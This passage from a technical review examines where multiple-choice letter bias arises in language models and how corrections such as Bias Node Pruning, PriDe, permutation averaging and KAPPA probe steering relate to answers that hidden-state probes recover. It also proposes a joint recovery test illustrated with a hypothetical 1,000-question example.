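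Bias Node Pruning transferred well between benchmarks. A bias vector from ARC-Challenge reduced Llama-3's CKLD on CommonsenseQA by 36 percent, compared with 22 percent for the vector from CommonsenseQA itself. This suggests that the vector isn't specific to the questions it came from.

The method removes only a small share of the weights, but it can make a model noticeably worse at summarisation. With 32 rows removed, Llama-3's score on a news summarisation test fell from 20.4 to 16.6 on ROUGE-1, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference. With eight rows removed, it fell only to 20.2. Choi and colleagues consider the loss acceptable because they designed the method for multiple-choice questions, but to avoid the loss on other tasks, a developer would have to keep a separate set of output weights for multiple-choice questions.

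Removing the direction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench2, a general benchmark for reward models, from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. Fein and colleagues call this non-inferior, using a statistical test that allows a loss of up to 5 points.

The equation behind Bias Node Pruning also gives a reason to prefer correction at the output. If the final state is an unbiased state plus a constant b, the bias adds the constant b W to the logits. The examiner could subtract that constant from the four letter logits and get the same benefit without changing any other token's logit. Changing the network helps more only if the bias varies between questions or interacts with their content, and pruning fixed rows isn't designed for either case.

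### How deep the preference lies

These studies find components in the second half of some networks that affect which letter the model chooses. Unbiased models need such components too, so the studies don't establish that the preference enters after the model has judged the options.

Choi and colleagues make the clearest claim that the preference arises in late layers. They measured the length of b at different layers and found it greatest near the end of all three models. But each layer adds to the residual stream, so its vectors usually get longer with depth, and the difference between two of them can grow even if it remains the same fraction of their length. The contrast between wrong and right answers should also be largest near the end, where the network prepares the letter it will output, even if an early layer caused the mistake. In Mistral, b was also longest in the late layers, yet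 pruning had no effect.

DoLa, a decoding method the same study used for comparison, gives a little support to the idea that the preference arises late. It divides the final token probabilities by those from an earlier layer, which should reduce the bias if the earlier layer already favours D. Instead, Llama-3's CKLD on ARC-Challenge rose slightly, from 0.494 to 0.524, and barely changed on the other two benchmarks. The preference was probably not yet visible as letter scores in the earlier layer. It could still have been present in another form, such as a preference for a position, that only later layers turn into a preference for a letter.

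The reward-model results can't show where the bias begins, because Fein and colleagues chose to take their directions from the final layer. Any preference that affects the reward has to pass through that layer, wherever it began.

CEDE's key heads lie between roughly half and four fifths of the way through Llama-2-7B, so whether they count as middle or late depends partly on the definition. The late-bias explanation depends on whether they act after the model has chosen an option, but Yang and colleagues didn't measure when the model chooses. Olmo 7B, which also has 32 layers, moves its answer to the last token within the same range of depths, so these heads could be part of the ordinary process of attaching a label.

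The evidence from GPT-2 is better. Some of its late value vectors directly raise the logit for A, and GPT-2 prefers A even when the options are random, so the preference doesn't depend on misjudging their content. But the logit lens shows only what each component adds directly to the output. The coefficients that scale those vectors depend on earlier layers, where the preference may already exist. GPT-2 is also a poor guide to models that can answer these questions.

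*Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (Tang, Duan and Cai, 2026) found position information much earlier, in a related experiment where models wrote multiple-choice questions. Many of the models preferred certain positions for the correct answer. Probes could partly predict the correct answer's position from the hidden states at the end of the question, before the model had written any options. The information was spread over many layers, and in Llama-3.2-3B it was clearest around layers 14 to 16 of 28.

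Tang and colleagues then tried to change where Llama-3.2-3B put the answer. They took 200 questions in which the model had placed the correct answer at A and added a direction associated with B to the state just before the last token of the question. This worked best in layers 11 to 15, and at layer 13 it moved more than 22 percent of the answers to B. A model writing a question can put the correct answer anywhere, so this preference doesn't override a judgement about which option is correct. The result shows only that a position preference can form halfway through a network, well before any letter appears.

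## Testing whether a correction recovers the answers the probe found

If a letter preference hides the answers that the probe finds, a correction should restore those same answers, not just raise accuracy by a similar amount. To check this, an experimenter has to compare the probe's answer with the corrected answer on each question.

### The joint recovery test

The test has five steps:

1. Train the knowledge probe and choose its layer without using any of the test questions.
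2. Run the model on the test questions and record for each one whether the output is right and whether the probe is right.
3. Correct the output without using the answer key, either by averaging over option orders or by dividing out a prior estimated on questions outside the test set.
4. Count how many wrong answers become right, separately for questions where the probe was right and questions where it was also wrong.
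5. Count the right answers that the correction loses.

The correction must not use the answer key, because the probe learned from correct-answer labels. A correction trained on those labels could learn the same patterns, and the two would then agree even if the model had no hidden answers to recover. Bias Node Pruning uses the answer key, but PriDe and permutation averaging do not.

### An example with 1,000 questions

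In a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions, the output and the probe are both right on 560, only the probe on 90, only the output on 40, and neither on 310. The table shows how a correction changes the output.

| Before the correction | Questions | Output right before | Output right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output right | 600 | 600 | 588 |
| Only the probe right | 90 | 0 | 27 |
| Neither right | 310 | 0 | 31 |
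| Total | 1,000 | 600 | 646 |

The correction raises the model's accuracy from 60.0 to 64.6 percent, close to the probe's 65.0, but it doesn't recover most of the answers the probe found. Of the 90 questions that the probe got right and the uncorrected model got wrong, the corrected model still gets 63 wrong. More than half of the answers that the correction fixes (31 of 58) are to questions that the probe also got wrong.

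If the correction had made the output match the probe on every question, the model would have got all of the 90 right and none of the 310, and it would have got wrong the 40 that only the output had right. Its accuracy would have been 65.0 percent, just 0.4 points higher than in the table.

The correction repairs 30 percent of the model's wrong answers on questions the probe got right, but only 10 percent of its other wrong answers. The 95 percent intervals are roughly 21 to 40 percent and 7 to 14 percent, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A test of 100 questions would have included only about nine that the probe alone got right, too few for this comparison.

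The probe may have been right by chance on some of the 90. If it picked a different option from the model's at random on 270 of the 400 questions the model got wrong, it would be right on about 90 of them. The experimenter can exclude most of these chance successes by counting the probe as right only when it picks the correct content in every option order.

If the 12 right answers that the correction loses come from the 40 that only the output had right, the letter preference may have produced them by accident. If they come from the 560 that both the output and the probe had right, the late-bias explanation doesn't predict their loss.

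### Sham priors and repeated runs

The probe may do best on questions where the model's choice was close, and almost any disturbance can change those choices. A higher repair rate among the 90 therefore doesn't yet show that a letter preference was keeping the model from giving the answers the probe found.

A sham prior tests whether a correction helps because it matches the model's letter preference or only because it changes the scores. If the estimated prior is 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 for A to D, the experimenter assigns the same four numbers to different letters, for example 0.20, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.30. Dividing by the sham changes the scores by equally large amounts but doesn't match the model's actual preference. Four different numbers allow 23 such rearrangements. The experimenter averages the results over all of them so that the comparison doesn't depend on one sham that happens to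 resemble the real prior or its reverse.

Suppose that, on average, the sham priors repair 10 of the 90 answers that only the probe found and 30 of the other 310, and turn 45 right answers wrong. The real prior then repairs 17 more of the 90 than a sham does, but only one more of the 310. This would connect the letter preference to about a fifth of the answers that only the probe found.

Permutation averaging needs a different control, because combining several runs can improve accuracy by cancelling random variation. The experimenter can average the same number of runs with the options in a fixed order and small changes to the wording of the instruction. If this corrects as many of the 90 answers as permutation averaging does, the improvement didn't come from reordering the options.

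Passing the test would connect the hidden answers to a letter or position preference, but it wouldn't show that the preference acts in the later layers. Showing that would require measuring the content lead and the offset at each layer.

### The closest published comparison

A limited search found no study that applies permutation averaging or prior estimation to the questions a model answers wrongly but a probe answers correctly. The closest comparison is by Tulchinskii and colleagues, who tested PriDe and their best attention head on the same benchmarks. The table gives accuracies in percent for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, prompted without worked examples.

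| Benchmark | Output | PriDe | Best head |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 38.8 | 63.0 | 63.4 |
| MMLU | 59.0 | 62.4 | 63.4 |
| CosmosQA | 80.6 | 84.7 | 84.0 |

PriDe comes within about a point of the head on all three benchmarks. We would expect this if a letter preference hid the head's choice, but the overall scores don't show whether PriDe and the head get the same questions right.

On HellaSwag, the uncorrected output was wrong on 61.2 percent of the questions. PriDe must have corrected at least 24.2 percentage points of these, and the head must have been right on at least 24.6. These add up to 48.8, which is less than 61.2, so the two sets could have no questions in common. That is unlikely, since both methods draw on the same model, but the figures are consistent with anything from no overlap to almost complete overlap.

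Much of PriDe's gain on HellaSwag seems to come from compensating for the unfamiliar prompt format. A single worked example raised the uncorrected output's score from 38.8 to 60.7 percent, and PriDe then added only 1.8 points. The head scored 64.1 percent with the same example.

Tulchinskii and colleagues call the two methods complementary because PriDe adjusts the output scores, while the head's choice comes from the middle of the network. Methods that work at different points in the network could still correct the same wrong answers, and comparing their answers question by question would show whether they do.

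### How KAPPA moves the output towards the probe

KAPPA, the intervention that Park and colleagues built on their two probes, tests whether the output will follow the knowledge probe. It changes the hidden state while the model is running. Let h be the last token's state at some layer. The knowledge probe computes one score per option, W_kᵀh + b_k, and the prediction probe computes W_pᵀh + b_p. KAPPA looks for the new state h′ that solves

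minimise ‖h′ − h‖² subject to W_pᵀh′ + b_p = W_kᵀh + b_k

The condition requires the prediction probe to give the new state the same scores the knowledge probe gave the old one. Among the states that meet this condition, KAPPA takes the one closest to h.

The method of Lagrange multipliers gives the solution. It shows that the smallest change must be a combination of the prediction probe's directions, the columns of W_p. Putting this back into the condition and solving gives

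h′ = h + W_p (W_pᵀW_p)⁻¹ (knowledge scores − prediction scores)

The inverse exists as long as the prediction probe's directions are linearly independent. The part of the state orthogonal to those directions stays the same.

For example, suppose the state has only two numbers, 1.5 and −1, and each probe gives one score, positive for A and negative for B. The prediction score is twice the first number, or 3, so the model would answer A. The knowledge score is the second number, −1, which favours B. W_p is (2, 0) and W_pᵀW_p is 4, so KAPPA adds (2, 0) × (−1 − 3) / 4 = (−2, 0). The new state is (−0.5, −1), and its prediction score is −1.

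In their experiments, Park and colleagues multiplied the knowledge scores by a factor α, which was 30 when they changed one layer and 10 when they changed several. With α = 30, the prediction score in the example would end at −30 instead of −1. A narrow lead in the knowledge probe therefore becomes a very wide one in the prediction scores.

### KAPPA's results

Park and colleagues compared KAPPA with DoLa, the decoding method that contrasts the final layer with an earlier one, and with contrastive activation addition (CAA), a form of activation steering. To build the CAA vector, they appended the correct letter to each training prompt in one run and a random wrong letter in another, and averaged the difference between the resulting states. They then added this fixed vector to the state at one layer for every test question. Accuracies are in percent:

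| Model and benchmark | Output | DoLa | CAA | KAPPA, 1 layer | KAPPA, 6 layers | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 56.7 | 55.6 | 62.3 | 67.8 | 73.5 | 76.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BBQ-Age | 59.9 | 59.6 | 65.8 | 73.8 | 76.8 | 89.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BBQ-Religion | 67.6 | 64.9 | 68.8 | 75.7 | 68.8 | 78.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 32.6 | 33.2 | 32.9 | 34.9 | 36.6 | 36.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, TruthfulQA | 58.8 | 58.5 | 61.1 | 60.6 | 64.1 | 80.1 |
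| Qwen3 14B, TruthfulQA | 71.6 | 71.3 | 73.6 | 73.3 | 77.7 | 85.8 |
| Qwen3 14B, GSM8K | 63.5 | 62.6 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 60.8 | 56.6 |

On TruthfulQA, KAPPA with six layers closed 86 percent of the gap between output and probe in Llama, but only 25 percent in Qwen 2.5. Llama's gain held when the researchers drew new wrong options for the test questions ten times. KAPPA averaged 73.7 percent across those draws, compared with 56.4 percent for the unchanged model.

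Changing more layers doesn't always help. With three layers changed, Llama scored 65.6 percent on TruthfulQA, less than with one. On MMLU Social Sciences, changing six layers lowered Llama's accuracy from 74.0 to 70.5 percent and made its output agree with the probe less often.

Single-layer KAPPA did worse than CAA on TruthfulQA in four of the five models in the main comparison. Raising α from 30 to 80 put it ahead in those four, but CAA's strength had also been fixed without tuning. The CAA vector is the same for every question, so it carries no information about which option the probe favours. Each letter was correct about equally often, so the vector shouldn't favour any one letter either. CAA still closed 29 percent of Llama's gap on TruthfulQA, so part of the gap can be closed without reading an answer from each question's hidden state.

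The published totals put a lower limit on the share of the probe's answers that KAPPA recovered. On Llama's TruthfulQA prompts, the probe led the output by 19.6 points, so the probe was right and the output wrong on at least 19.6 percent of them. After the six-layer change, the lead was 2.8 points and the two disagreed on 22.4 percent of prompts, so the probe was right and the output wrong on at most (22.4 + 2.8) / 2 = 12.6 percent. KAPPA therefore repaired at least about 36 percent of the errors on which the probe was right, and it may have repaired many more.

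KAPPA moves a model's output towards the probe's choice whether that choice is right or wrong, so it can reduce accuracy when the probe is less accurate than the model. On GSM8K, Qwen3 14B's output was 63.5 percent accurate and the probe 56.6 percent. Single-layer KAPPA raised the agreement between them from 63.5 to 73.8 percent, but the output's accuracy fell to 53.0 percent, lower than the probe's.

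### Why steering doesn't identify the cause

The knowledge probe learned from the answer key, and KAPPA writes the probe's choice into the model's state. If the experimenter replaced the probe's scores with a human expert's answers, KAPPA could push the output towards those answers too, and accuracy would rise even if the model had never represented them. The results show that the prediction probe's directions affect the answer, but not that the model itself had reached the knowledge probe's answer.

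The balanced prompts that Park and colleagues chose also make their experiment poorly suited to detecting letter bias. An experimenter could measure the effect of any remaining fixed preference by averaging KAPPA's changes over many questions and applying that average change to every test question. Any accuracy gained this way could come from correcting a constant preference, but the rest of KAPPA's gain must depend on the individual question.

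Other results suggest that KAPPA mostly changes something other than a preference for a letter. Park and colleagues compared the prediction probe's directions with those that directly set the letters' logits. At the layers KAPPA changes, the two sets were on average 65 to 70 degrees apart. Identical directions would be 0 degrees apart, and random ones are about 89. They conclude that KAPPA acts on a more abstract representation, which later layers turn into a letter.

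KAPPA's limited transfer between benchmarks supports the same conclusion. A general letter preference should carry over from one subject to another, as PriDe's prior largely did, but KAPPA's probes mostly worked only on tasks that needed similar skills. When the researchers applied probes from arithmetic or logic questions to BBH's language tasks, the probes mainly repaired answers in subtasks that involve logic, such as working out dates, and seldom in film recommendation. One of the better transfers was from TruthfulQA to BBQ-Age, where a preference for particular symbols could not have carried over because one labeled its options with digits and the other with letters.

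KAPPA can also change answers when there are no options. When Qwen 2.5 answered TruthfulQA questions in its own words, KAPPA raised its accuracy from 41.7 to 44.2 percent, as graded by GPT-4o-mini. The gain is small, but letter bias can't explain it. On GSM8K, the same model solved 91.6 percent of the problems when it wrote freely and 47.8 percent when it had to choose a letter immediately. The probe reached only 50.3 percent, so most of the answers the model can work out in writing were not available to this probe when the model chose a letter.

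Park and colleagues found that the knowledge and prediction directions are nearly perpendicular in the later layers, and they call this separation the "structural driver" of the gap. In Llama, the angle between the directions had a rank correlation of 0.976 with the size of the gap across eight benchmarks, but in Qwen 2.5 the correlation was 0.619 and not statistically significant. Some of this correlation is built in, because the angle compares the knowledge probe with the prediction probe, and the gap compares the knowledge probe with the output that the prediction probe was trained to reproduce.

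The order in which the two signals appear fits the late-bias explanation somewhat better. On TruthfulQA, the accuracy of Llama's knowledge probe rises steadily through the layers, while that of the prediction probe lags at first and then rises sharply. The correct answer may be readable in earlier layers than the model's own choice. But that choice could result from a preference for definite answers just as easily as from a preference for certain letters.

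### From the results to a diagnosis and a score

The joint test separates the possible causes better when combined with the layer measurements, text scoring and probe controls from earlier sections.

| Diagnosis | Result of the joint test | Further evidence | Score to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late offset | The correction repairs most errors on which the probe was right and few others, and a sham prior does not | The correct option leads in every order at a middle layer, before a constant offset appears | Accuracy after permutation averaging, next to the uncorrected accuracy |
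| Failed letter binding | The correction repairs few of the probe's answers | Scoring the text of the options gives the probe's answer | Letter accuracy and text accuracy, as two separate scores |
| Order-dependent judgement | Different sets of option orders repair different questions | The content that the model favours at middle layers changes with the order | Average accuracy over the orders, with the share of questions right in all of them |
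| Probe artefact | Neither the correction nor text scoring repairs the probe's answers | A classifier that sees only the words does as well as the probe, or the probe fails on other benchmarks | Average accuracy over the orders, with no credit for the probe's answers |

When the offset arises late, after the model has compared the options, the averaged score is the best estimate of how often the model picks the right content. The uncorrected score still matters to anyone who will use the model with a single prompt, because they will get the biased answers. If the same pattern appears but the offset is present before the model compares the options, the evaluator should report the same two scores and drop the claim that the bias is late.

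When binding fails, letter accuracy correctly describes how the model will do on a lettered exam but understates what the model can tell about the options. But text accuracy also depends on the options' wording. Deng found further evidence that choosing content and producing an answer can fail separately. The same damage to a network changed up to 100 percent of the answers models had to write out, but only 3 to 39 percent of their choices when Deng scored the options' text. These failures came from deliberate damage, so they don't show how often binding fails in an intact model.

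If the model's judgement itself depends on the order of the options, there may be no single answer for a correction to recover. Average accuracy over different orders is still a fair measure of performance. The share of questions the model gets right in every order shows how much of that performance is stable.

It is hard to show that a probe's result is an artefact, because a correction that fails to recover the probe's answers may just be too weak. Failing to steer the model with the probe doesn't prove it either. Wong and colleagues note that their intervention on single options moved the model's state along only one direction, which may be too narrow if the model spreads the relevant information over several.

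Whatever the diagnosis, the evaluator should not report the accuracy of the probe or of KAPPA as the model's benchmark score, because both were trained on labelled questions from that benchmark. The evaluator can report either accuracy separately as the result of a trained readout.

A real model may well show a mixture of these patterns, as the invented one does. The evaluator of the invented model would report that accuracy was 60.0 percent before correction and 64.6 percent after it, and that the correction repaired 27 of the 90 answers that only the probe had found. The evaluator would be wrong to claim that the model knows the answers to 69 percent of the questions, which is the share that either the output or the probe got right. The failure to recover the other 63 answers could be due to failed binding, a judgement that changes with the order of the options, or the probe itself. To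 find out, the evaluator would have to score the option texts and run the probe controls on those questions.
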